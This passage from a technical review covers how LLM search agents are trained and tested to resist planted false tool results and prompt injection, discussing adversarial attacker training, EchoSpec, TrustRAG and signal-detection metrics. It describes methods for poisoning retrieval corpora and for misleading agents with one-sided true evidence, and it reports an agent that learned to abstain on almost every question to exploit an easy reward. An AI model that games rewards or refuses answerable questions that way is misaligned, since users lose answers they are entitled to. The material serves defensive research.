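GPT-Red reliably defeated OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and found more successful attacks than human testers in the same scenarios. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which the company described as its most robust model yet against prompt injection, though Wallace and colleagues add that "robustness remains far from solved". OpenAI has used earlier versions of the attacker to train each production model since GPT-5.2, so the method is practical at large scale.

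Their work covers hidden instructions and attempts to obtain forbidden content, but not false claims. There is good reason to doubt that resistance to hidden instructions would carry over to false claims. A model can safely refuse every instruction in a tool result, but it uses the tool to learn facts, so it can't reject every claim the tool returns.

Some of the training might carry over anyway. A defender that learns to check who wrote a text, and what the writer could gain from it, might assess claims the same way. Researchers could test this by measuring how often the model adopts false results that contain no hidden instructions, before and after such training.

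The method could be adapted to false claims. An attacker would write a false passage and earn a reward if the agent repeated it, while the agent would earn one for answering correctly. Without limits, the attacker would do best with falsehoods that nobody could detect, and the agent would learn nothing. The attacker would have to be required to leave enough true evidence for a careful agent to find the answer.

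### Rules for building the training data

These experiments suggest five rules for planting false results, although no experiment has tested them together. The first is to include each question in two versions, one with a true result and one with a false result. If false results appear mainly with questions about politics, an agent can learn to doubt political pages instead of false ones. In Su and colleagues' data, the same kind of imbalance linked LOW labels to the verdict "refuted". With equal numbers of the two versions, an agent that always accepts the passage's answer will be right only half the time, and on questions with two possible answers, so will an agent that always picks the other one.

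Matching a true and a false version of every question, as Yang and colleagues' GRPO experiment did, isn't enough by itself. The agent must also be able to find the truth. Suppose a question asks when a museum opened, the agent doesn't know, and a passage gives a year. The museum's own records may or may not be available. The table shows the outcome reward for three ways of responding.

| What the agent does | Passage true, records available | Passage false, records available | Passage false, no records |
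|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the passage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubts the passage and abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the records | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle case, only checking earns a reward, so the agent can learn to check. In the last case, every response scores 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Questions without reachable answers are useful only if abstaining earns credit. *EchoSpec* also includes specially built training worlds (see "Rewards that pay for checking and for abstaining").

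Planted false passages should not be recognizable by their style. If a language model writes them while the true passages come from real websites, the agent may learn to recognize the model's prose. Having the same model rewrite the true passages would remove much of that clue. Developers can check for other clues by training a simple classifier to pick out the false passages without seeing the questions or any other evidence. The classifier should do no better than chance on matched pairs. Judging passages by style can also do harm outside training, since Zhan and colleagues found that cautious wording made models more likely to reject true claims.

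This rule applies to accidental clues, not to real signs of reliability. A page that cites official records deserves more trust than an anonymous page that cites nothing, and an agent should be able to learn this. The training data should include such signs and make them about as informative as they are in practice, which means that some well-documented pages should be wrong and many anonymous ones should be right.

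The share of false results determines the reliability that the agent learns to expect. If half the passages are false and nothing distinguishes them, then $r$ is 0.5, and an agent with a confidence $p$ of 0.8 should keep its own answer. If it keeps doing this with sources where $r$ = 0.95, it will be right 80% of the time instead of the 95% it would get by deferring. If only 10% of passages are false, the same agent does best by always deferring, so training gives it no reason to doubt any passage.

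Varying the share by source avoids this dilemma. An agent that can recognize the worse sources then earns the most outcome reward by deferring only to the better ones, as in the earlier example where one result in ten came from a bad source. The names of the sources should change during training, or the agent could memorize which ones to trust instead of learning the signs that distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

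The visible-fault experiments also suggest starting with few false results and always keeping some rollouts free of them. Developers need to measure the share of rollouts affected, since even a low rate per tool call can affect most rollouts when tasks are long. The best share probably depends on how well the agent can find the truth. As it improves, it can learn from more false results without losing most of its rewards.

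Finally, developers should keep some kinds of falsehood out of training and use them only for testing. An agent trained on altered dates might learn to catch them and still believe a forged quotation. In AgentRobustBench, training on other disturbances raised accuracy on tasks with misleading tool names and descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including those misleading cases in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%, so training on other disturbances alone produced only a little over a third of that gain.

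Su and colleagues found a similar limit when they added a bonus for giving the same correct verdict with original and swapped labels. On swapped labels, the version with the bonus scored higher than trust-swap augmentation alone, but the difference was within chance. When they instead lowered every HIGH label to MEDIUM and every MEDIUM label to LOW, a change absent from training, the version with the bonus did about one point worse, which a test using only swapped labels would have missed.

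## Rewards that pay for checking and for abstaining

An agent trained with an outcome reward can learn from planted false results to doubt its tools only when it can also find the truth, because it gets no reward for abstaining. Developers can remove that restriction by changing what they reward.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the developers choose. If the agent's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

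$$p - \lambda(1-p) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Kalai and colleagues proposed this penalty, which is written here in terms of λ instead of the threshold. The table shows the average reward for answering.

| Chance of being right | λ = 0 (threshold 0%) | λ = 0.1 (9%) | λ = 1 (50%) | λ = 4 (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
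| 5% | +0.05 | −0.045 | −0.90 | −3.75 |
| 30% | +0.30 | +0.23 | −0.40 | −2.50 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.56 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.89 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

The penalty λ should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. A λ of 4 might suit an agent that looks up drug doses, while a λ of 0.1 discourages only guesses that are very unlikely to be right.

The penalty also makes checking more valuable. Under an outcome reward, a check pays only if it leads to the right answer. With a penalty, it also pays if it exposes a wrong answer and the agent then abstains. Let $u$ be the chance of that happening when the agent's answer is wrong. If checks never make the agent abandon a right answer for an abstention, the gain from checking becomes

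$$(1+\lambda)\left(qv - (1-q)h\right) + \lambda q u - c$$

where $q$, $v$, $h$ and $c$ have the same meanings as in the earlier inequality. With $q$ = 0.2, $v$ = 0.1, $h$ = 0.01 and no cost for checking, the gain is 0.012 under an outcome reward. With λ = 1 and $u$ = 0.4 it is 0.104, nearly nine times as much.

However, the penalty deters the agent only from answers it is unsure of. An agent that reads a false page and becomes 95% sure of it will still answer at λ = 4. The agent also has to learn to be less confident when the evidence is poor, which requires training data in which confident beliefs are sometimes wrong.

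### How GRPO cancels the penalty

Standard GRPO largely undoes this reward. Suppose that of six rollouts on a question, two abstain and four answer wrongly. Each abstention earns 0 and each wrong answer earns −λ, so the mean reward is −2λ/3 and the standard deviation is 0.471λ. Each abstention then has an advantage of (2λ/3) / 0.471λ, or +1.41, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (−λ/3) / 0.471λ, or −0.71. Because λ cancels, a penalty of 0.1 pushes the agent toward abstaining exactly as hard as a penalty of 4. Yang and colleagues prove in *EchoSpec* that λ cancels in every group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers.

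The cancellation can train the agent to do the opposite of what the reward should encourage. For example, at λ = 0.1, two groups of six might each contain two abstentions and four answers, with one of the eight answers correct. That accuracy of 12.5% is above the 9% threshold, so the agent should keep answering.

| Advantage of an abstention | Group with one right answer | Group with none | Average |
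|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | −0.293 | +1.414 | +0.561 |
| Not divided | −0.117 | +0.067 | −0.025 |

Division inflates the tiny differences in the failed group until they outweigh the success in the other group. Standard GRPO at λ = 0.1 raised the abstention rate on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 training steps.

The fix is to subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. The advantages in the failed group are then +0.067 and −0.033 at λ = 0.1, and +2.67 and −1.33 at λ = 4, so they grow in proportion to λ. With this change, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 gradually increased abstention on questions with deleted evidence from 31% to 45%, while accuracy on the original corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

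The same arithmetic may explain a failure in *To Answer or to Abstain*, which gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention. These rewards should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. An agent trained this way from scratch ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions. The paper attributes the collapse to the agent exploiting an easy reward, since refusing takes less work than searching. But the training method also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so in a group with no right answers, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining has the same effect as one of 0.9.

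### Five altered versions of the corpus

EchoSpec combines the λ reward with planted falsehoods. Yang and colleagues altered the Wikipedia corpus in five ways and specified the right output for each. The table shows how each alteration applies to the question of what year William Flannery's client, William Randolph Hearst, entered publishing.

| Version | Change to the corpus | Right output |
|---|---|---|
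| Duplicated evidence | Adds paraphrases of the passage about Hearst | 1887 |
| False echoes | Adds unsupported claims that the year was 1890 | 1887 |
| True echoes | Adds the same claims with the year 1887 | 1887 |
| Rewritten evidence | Changes the year in the Hearst passage to 1890 | 1890 |
| Deleted evidence | Hides the passages that give the answer | Abstain |

No simple habit earns the reward in every version. An agent that believes whatever is repeated fails when the echoes are false, and one that answers from memory fails when the evidence has been rewritten. Style is also little help in spotting false echoes, because they have the same wording as true ones apart from the answer. Given one of each, a simple classifier based on word counts picked the false one 60–68% of the time, against 50% by chance.

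The rewritten version rewards the agent for repeating a false year from the encyclopedia article. Every version treats the primary passage as correct whenever it is present. The agent can learn to prefer an article to a bare claim, which is a useful distinction between sources, but this training can't teach it to doubt a detailed article that is wrong.

### Demonstrations of searching past the echoes

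The starting models rarely searched past the echoes, so Yang and colleagues began with worked demonstrations, which gave reinforcement learning a behavior to strengthen. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model attempted training questions on original and altered corpora with a temporary note in its prompt. The note contained the chain of articles that led to the answer and an instruction to keep searching until the model had confirmed the answer there or run out of searches.

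The researchers kept an attempt only if it passed three checks. First, it had to reach the primary evidence and give the right answer, or abstain after at least three searches when the evidence was missing. Second, it could search for an article by name only if that name was in the question or in a passage it had already retrieved, so it couldn't just follow the note. Third, its reasoning could not mention the note. The researchers then deleted the note from the 3,582 remaining demonstrations and trained the smaller model to imitate them. Nearly half of the demonstrations used the original corpus, so the model also saw ordinary searches.

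Without such a note, the larger model deferred to echoes about as often as the smaller one, so the note evidently led the larger model to behave in a way it seldom would have unprompted.

### The evidence condition and the bonus

In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent attempted each question six times on the original corpus and six times on an altered one. The reward used λ = 0.1 and added an evidence condition and a bonus. Under the evidence condition, a right answer earned the full point if the agent had retrieved the primary evidence and 0.25 if it had not. The bonus was 0.3 for retrieving that evidence, plus up to 0.15 for the articles leading to it. The scores for the Hearst question with false echoes would be as follows.

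| What the agent retrieved | Final response | Reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both articles | 1887 | +1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Both articles | Abstains | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both articles | 1890 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Only echoes | 1887, by guessing | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only echoes | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only echoes | 1890 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The bonus depends on what the agent retrieved and not on its final response, so it adds the same amount whether the agent answers or abstains. It therefore rewards searching without changing the threshold for answering. The evidence condition raises that threshold when the agent lacks the primary evidence. The agent should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or 29%, compared with 9% when it has the evidence.

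When the researchers had deleted the evidence, abstaining earned a full point. This reward is ten times the penalty for a wrong answer, so it probably encourages abstention more than λ does. If an agent has found nothing and thinks there is an even chance that the evidence is missing, abstaining earns 0.5 on average. Guessing earns at most 0.075 on average, even if the guess would certainly be right if the question were answerable.

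### What the training achieved

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Deference covers only questions the agent answered correctly on the original corpus, while evidence found and accuracy cover all questions.

| Training | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Evidence found, eight echoes | Accuracy, eight echoes | Abstention, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
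| Exact match | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| λ reward, no demonstrations | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

EchoSpec cut deference to eight echoes by about half, averaged over three training runs. In single runs on other models, deference fell from 62.5% to 30.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 70.0% to 30.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The trained Qwen2.5-7B agents also remained resistant with two search engines they had not trained with, deferring on 29.4% of questions with BGE and 25.1% with BM25.

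On the Hearst question, the trained agent's first search returned echoes alongside an article on Flannery, which named Hearst as Flannery's client. The agent then searched for Hearst's biography and his entry into publishing, found the passage that gave the year 1887, and answered correctly.

The training seems to have improved the agent's judgment as well as its searching. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it found the primary evidence slightly more often than EchoSpec (29.5% of questions versus 25.8%) but answered fewer questions correctly (11.0% versus 16.7%).

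On seven ordinary test sets, EchoSpec answered about 35 of every 100 questions correctly and 39 wrongly, and abstained on 26. Exact-match training produced about 37 right answers and 61 wrong ones, so EchoSpec gave about two fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. Its abstentions were fairly well chosen, since Search-R1 gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions that EchoSpec declined.

### Which parts mattered

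When trained with the λ reward alone, without demonstrations, the agent deferred to eight echoes 69.4% of the time, more than before any training. It found the primary evidence on only 9.4% of questions, so GRPO must have had few groups of rollouts containing a successful search to reinforce. The key-and-hammer game predicts this kind of failure when the useful behavior is rare at the start.

Once the agent had learned from the demonstrations, the special features of the reward made little difference to deference. Deference to eight echoes was 32.4% with the full method in the matching run, 29.3% with λ set to zero, 31.1% without the evidence condition, and 29.1% without the bonus.

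Without the penalty, abstention on deleted evidence fell from 39.6% in the matching run to 20.6%. The evidence condition helped mainly when the echoes were true, raising the share of questions on which the agent found the primary evidence from 26.3% to 31.3%. The bonus made a modest difference when the demonstrations were weaker.

Reinforcement learning was still necessary, since demonstrations alone left deference at 47.2%. But the researchers never removed the penalty, the evidence condition and the bonus all at once, so a plain exact-match reward, applied after the demonstrations and on the altered corpora, might reduce deference just as much.

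When the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own demonstrations, with the same kind of note, instead of using a larger teacher's, deference after the full training was 51.5%. More than half of the improvement over the untrained model disappeared. Developers of the largest models have no larger teacher, but their models may already search past echoes often enough to produce good demonstrations themselves.

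### Where the training falls short

Under eight echoes, the agent's accuracy was 16.7%, triple the starting model's but below the 27.3% it scored on the original corpus. The agent still failed to find the primary evidence on about three questions in four.

Its abstention also depends only weakly on whether evidence is missing. The Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was deleted and on 27.8% when it was intact. That difference of about 10 points is hardly larger than the untrained models' difference. Llama learned the distinction better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions without the evidence and 25.0% with it, but that result comes from one run.

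Some of the resistance depends on familiar wording. The agent deferred 19.0% of the time on the test set whose echoes came from the same language model as the training echoes, and 38.8% of the time on the set whose echoes came from a different model. Most of the gap came from questions where the agent missed the primary evidence. On those, it deferred to echoes in the familiar style 31.9% of the time and to the others 57.0% of the time. It had apparently learned, in part, to recognize the style of the training echoes. True and false training echoes were matched so that style could not separate them, but the agent could still learn to distrust both.

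All the tests used Wikipedia and questions with a known chain of articles. On the live web, developers would often not know which page should count as primary evidence, so they could not check the evidence condition or calculate the bonus. Operators of commercial sites could also write their pages to look like primary sources.

### Filtering results at answer time

Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and filter what it reads. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. The first stage represents the meaning of each retrieved passage as a list of numbers and uses these to sort the passages into two clusters. Passages written to promote the same false answer tend to be unusually alike, so the software removes a tight cluster. It also measures how many words the passages share, to avoid removing genuine passages that fall in the same cluster as a single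 false one. In the second stage, the language model writes down what it already knows about the question and compares this with the remaining passages. It then discards passages that conflict or are irrelevant and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

In one test, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model answered HotpotQA questions after an attacker had planted one false passage for each one. The filter raised accuracy from 28% to 74% and cut the share of successful attacks from 68% to 13%. The first stage alone reached only 38% accuracy, as expected when a single false passage has no copies to cluster with. Most of the protection came from the model's own knowledge, which let it answer 57% of the questions without any documents.

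Yang and colleagues tested TrustRAG on their untrained Qwen model and then on top of EchoSpec.

| Method | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Evidence found, eight echoes | Accuracy, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| Both | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

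TrustRAG's filter reduced deference more than the training did when there were eight echoes, but it helped much less against a single echo because there was no cluster to find. It also can't retrieve what the agent never searched for. On the Hearst question, the filter removed the echoes, and the untrained agent then stopped and abstained without looking up Hearst.

The two methods work well together because filtering removes the echoes and training teaches the agent to keep searching. However, TrustRAG treats true copies like false ones, so adding it can also lower accuracy. With eight true echoes in the corpus, it roughly halved the untrained model's accuracy, from 51.7% to 25.1% on one test set and from 42.5% to 20.8% on the other. On ordinary questions, adding it to EchoSpec lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 44.1%.

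A filter can also lower deference simply by making the agent abstain. MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a model debate the retrieved documents, cut deference to one echo to 7.4%, but abstained on 76% of questions when the corpus contained no false claims.

### Other ways to change the reward

AWA-RL, the method in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gives a larger reward for abstaining on harder questions. Developers first measure how often the agent answers each training question correctly. At the best setting, the reward for abstaining is about 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.37 on one it gets right a tenth of the time. The software then adjusts these rewards if the agent abstains too much or too little. For an agent first trained on demonstrations, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while correct answers as a share of all questions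 fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

This reward depends on how hard a question is, not on the quality of the sources, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce credulity. When Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent, it deferred to eight echoes on 58.6% of questions and never abstained when the evidence was missing. The limit of four searches was partly responsible for this, because the agent often asked for a fifth, but when allowed eight searches, it still abstained less than 1% of the time. It also abstained on at most 1.1% of ordinary questions, compared with about 19% in the original paper. The released version or the test conditions probably differed from the original, so the comparison is not a fair test of the reward.

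Citation-based rubric rewards give an agent credit for citing evidence that supports its answer. *Chaining the Evidence* describes a method where a language model splits each question into single facts that a full solution must establish. A judge model then counts how many of these facts are both supported by the agent's cited pages and connected to its answer. A right answer earns between 0.7 and 1 depending on that share, and a wrong answer earns 0. On a set of hard web questions averaging 10.1 facts each, a 30-billion-parameter agent established 4.5 before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training with an outcome reward and 5.2 after training with the rubric reward. This is direct evidence that rewarding an agent for support makes it gather more. However, the judge checks whether a page supports a fact, not whether the page is right, and none of the tests included planted false pages.

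*CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced conformal agentic search, which weights training by the agent's confidence. The software measures the probability that the model assigned to the words of its final answer, and halves the weight of roughly the least confident quarter of rollouts. A lucky guess therefore earns less reinforcement, while a confident error receives the full penalty. The method also varies the number of passages that each search returns. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged an exact-match score of 0.401 on seven test sets, compared with 0.336 for Search-R1, although removing the confidence weighting lowered the score only to 0.384. The weighting can fail to discourage credulity, because a clear false statement can make an agent very confident. If the answer key repeats the error, training fully reinforces the agent's belief in it.

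Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), addresses the override rate most directly. It samples some answers without documents and others with them, then scores the answers from memory as if the model had given them after reading the documents. If they do better than the answers that used the documents, training makes the model more likely to keep them. The method also reduces the penalty when an answer from memory fails, so that the model doesn't abandon its own knowledge merely because documents are usually helpful.

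The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions that it could answer on its own, pairing each question with a false document. The table shows the average share it still answered correctly.

| Training | Right despite a false document |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 55.5% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.4% |

The middle row matters as much as the last because it shows that an ordinary outcome reward doubled the model's resistance when half the training documents were false. This supports the view that the reward teaches distrust when false results are common and the model can reach the truth. GRPO had barely changed adoption in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, where the model often had no right answer to fall back on. The test here used the same kind of altered documents as the training, so some of the gain may come from recognizing them. The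 documents were also fixed, so the model could not search for better evidence.

Search agents can also rely too much on their own memory, inventing evidence from it when their searches come up short. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to avoid this. The agent sees its own recollection beside the search results, declares which it relied on, and earns a reward if its answer matches the declared source. Invented evidence fell by about three-quarters compared with Search-R1. Rewarding the use of memory would help an agent that gives up correct knowledge too easily, but could make an agent that invents evidence worse. An agent with both faults would need some training questions where its memory is right and the search results are wrong, and others where the reverse is true.

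## How to test for calibrated source skepticism

The adoption rate covers only false results, so an agent can lower it by rejecting more results of every kind, without learning to judge its sources. Suppose agent A adopts 90% of the true results it sees and 70% of the false ones, while agent B adopts 60% and 40%. B repeats far fewer falsehoods, but A is better at telling true results from false ones by the measure used in signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception. The theory separates this ability from an agent's overall tendency to accept results.

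### Sensitivity and bias

In this theory, an agent forms an impression of how believable each result is and adopts the result if the impression is above a threshold. Impressions of true results vary around one average, and impressions of false results vary around another, usually lower. In the simplest version, both sets of impressions follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. When $d'$ is 0, the agent cannot tell true results from false ones.

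We can't observe the impressions directly, but we can infer where the threshold lies from the adoption rates. Agent A adopts 90% of true results, and 90% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its average, so A's threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the average for true results. A also adopts 70% of false results, which puts the same threshold 0.52 standard deviations below the average for false results. The average for true results is therefore 0.76 standard deviations higher than the average for false ones.

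If $H$ is the share of true results the agent adopts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

The bias $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The agent accepts results readily when $c$ is negative and reluctantly when $c$ is positive.

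| Agent | True results adopted | False results adopted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| A with B's bias | 65% | 35% | 0.76 | 0 |

If A became as cautious as B, it would adopt more true results and fewer false ones than B. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because A and B each correctly accept or reject 60% of results when half are false.

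Real models can differ in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether to call a tool. Two models had almost equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most questions. Training can also change bias alone. Dong and colleagues steered four models toward acting, then trained the original models to imitate the steered versions. The trained models acted more readily, with no significant change in sensitivity.

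A warning had a similar effect in *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, each paired with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organization, and gave models simulated tools for acting on them. Warning Gemini-3.6-Flash about misinformation cut its harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its legitimate actions from 89% to 48%. By the formulas above, $c$ rose from −0.34 to +0.76, while $d'$ fell from 1.78 to 1.43, a drop that could be due to chance with this many notices. The warning made the model act more cautiously, with no sign that its actions became more discerning, although its ratings of the notices did distinguish false ones from legitimate ones better than before.

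Skepticism can be selective. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a briefing on misinformation tactics widened the gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale. However, a model may not act in line with its ratings.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when an agent adopts nearly every true result. Adopting 100% of them would make $d'$ infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of true results adopted and 1 to the total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). With this correction, $z(H)$ is 2.33 for an agent that adopts 50 true results out of 50 and 3.09 for one that adopts 500 out of 500. At that ceiling, $d'$ depends partly on the size of the test, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns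 that differences between models then come only from their false alarms. A test should therefore include true results hard enough that agents reject some of them.

### Matched results and answers without the tool

As with training data, each test question should come with a true result and a false one that match in length, style and apparent source, so that an agent can't score well by rejecting everything or by distrusting a topic or a writing style. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly tests a warning that information may be unreliable in three conditions: with false information, with true information and with none.

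The agent should also answer every question without the tool, ideally several times. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether a right answer after a false result came from memory or from weighing evidence. Calculating the override rate also requires this baseline.

*DeepStress*, in which Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with generated documents, shows how much the no-search baseline matters. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. It had answered 66% correctly with no search tool, so most of its apparent resistance was probably memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard web-research questions, it answered 2% correctly without search, and false documents left the tested systems' accuracy close to zero.

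Search-R1 correctly answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions without search and at most 21% when given false documents. The false documents evidently caused it to miss some questions it could answer without search, but calculating its override rate would require results for each question.

### Several levels of reliability

Sensitivity measures whether an agent can tell true results from false ones. Calibrated source skepticism also requires the agent to be more cautious with less reliable sources, so a test needs sources with several known levels of reliability. A test with only one level may not distinguish a calibrated agent from one that is equally cautious with every source.

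If a source is right with probability $r$, and accepting a true result is worth as much as rejecting a false one, the ideal bias is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-r}{r}$$

For agent A's sensitivity of 0.76, this gives the following adoption rates.

| Share of the source's results that are true | Ideal adoption of true results | Ideal adoption of false results |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
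| 70% | 93% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 30% | 23% | 7% |

With the best source, an agent that judges results this poorly should accept almost everything, including the falsehoods. A credulous agent's rates would be the same in every row. The change in $c$ from the 70% source to the 30% source directly measures calibration. It should be 2.24 for an agent with A's sensitivity and is zero for a credulous agent.

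*Represented but misread* (2026) uses a similar check in a study of whether models can recognize AI-written text. Its prompts state that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts come from an AI, which should change a model's bias but not its sensitivity. A test of search agents could state a source's accuracy in the same way, but it should also let agents infer it from a track record, because web pages seldom come with an accuracy figure. For example, the agent could first see each source's answers to ten questions that the agent can check itself. Swapping the labels on sources, as in TrustSwap, shows whether a label affects the agent, but not whether the effect is the right size.

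### Reputation and reliability

An agent can seem calibrated because it favors famous names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning but different named sources. Several models strongly preferred some sources to others. Models' choices often differed from the preferences they expressed when asked directly. In a test with real news stories, telling models not to favor any source did little to reduce these preferences.

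Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time as the source of health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Others depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its social media handle.

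A model's preference for certain sites can also outweigh an item's quality. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 newer models search for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of items in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. Among cases where the model selected just one of the two, the median rate of choosing the worse item was 68% when it came from a site the model preferred and the better item came from a site the model avoided. When the sites were reversed, the median was 2%.

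A test that compares the BBC with an anonymous blog can't separate judgment from a fixed preference for the BBC. Researchers can rule out that preference by inventing sources and controlling how accurate each one is. A second set of questions should use familiar names, because a good reputation is evidence and an agent that ignored it would do worse.

Song and colleagues also showed that training can create a preference for an invented source. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products in which one made-up shop had the better product 80% of the time. When the models later chose between equally good products, they picked that shop 70–75% of the time. When each shop had the better product half the time in training, the models picked that same shop about 50% of the time. The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization rather than reinforcement learning with search, but their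 results suggest that models can learn from training data which sources tend to be better.

### How a page looks and whether it is true

Rousseau and colleagues separately varied whether a page looked trustworthy, whether it was relevant and whether it was true. Each search returned one paragraph written for that query. To make a page look untrustworthy, the software gave it a sensational style and an address from a list of misleading and fake news sites. One such page, which was accurate, began "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game".

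Twelve systems attempted 200 questions from each of two collections. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers followed by the share of wrong ones. On the remaining questions, the system abstained, reached the limit of 100 searches or failed to mark a final answer.

| System | True pages that look trustworthy | True pages that look untrustworthy | False pages that look trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
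| Search-R1 | 80.2% / 19.5% | 79.0% / 21.0% | 10.5% / 89.5% |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8% / 28.4% | 40.9% / 20.5% | 11.1% / 59.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0% / 15.0% | 62.0% / 15.5% | 29.0% / 26.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% / 3.8% | 33.0% / 4.0% | 24.2% / 8.2% |

GPT-5-mini at high effort seldom gave a wrong answer, but its correct answers fell by nearly half when accurate pages looked disreputable. It usually kept searching until it reached the limit, which would often be wise on the real web, where disreputable-looking sites deserve less trust. Search-R1 almost always answered incorrectly when the pages were false.

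The experiment can't show whether agents use appearance well, because the researchers varied only one property at a time. Every disreputable-looking page was true and every false page looked respectable, so appearance never helped an agent find the truth. A better test would make 80% of the respectable-looking pages true and 30% of the disreputable-looking ones. A calibrated agent should trust the respectable-looking pages more, and its accuracy should rise when it can see how the pages look.

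Rousseau and colleagues also proposed a score that gives full credit for a right answer, none for a wrong one, and more credit for abstaining when less of the evidence is reliable. If none of the evidence is reliable, an agent that always abstains gets a perfect score. GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96 on average when one of the three properties was at its worst, but only 0.63 when all the pages were good. The score is informative only alongside results for good pages, where abstaining gets no credit.

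### Copies, new tools and new falsehoods

When half the *DeepStress* pages were false, the false ones contradicted one another while the true ones agreed, so an agent could do well by choosing the most common claim. A test should compare how an agent responds to three independent reports and to three copies of one report. For example, the independent reports could cite different official records, while the copies all cite one press release. By the Bayesian rule, the independent reports should change the agent's belief more, so an agent that responds equally to both is just counting pages.

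The test should include kinds of falsehood that developers kept out of training, and unfamiliar tools, such as a database with a wrong entry. These cases should again come with matched true results, since an agent could otherwise pass by distrusting every unfamiliar tool.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies attacks that mislead agents with true evidence. For example, accurate reports about a drug's side effects could suggest that the drug is dangerous if the trials showing that side effects are rare are left out. A test that only labels results true or false would miss this kind of deception. Testers should therefore include questions where every page is accurate but the selection is one-sided, and make the missing evidence available through another search.

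### Attacks that adapt

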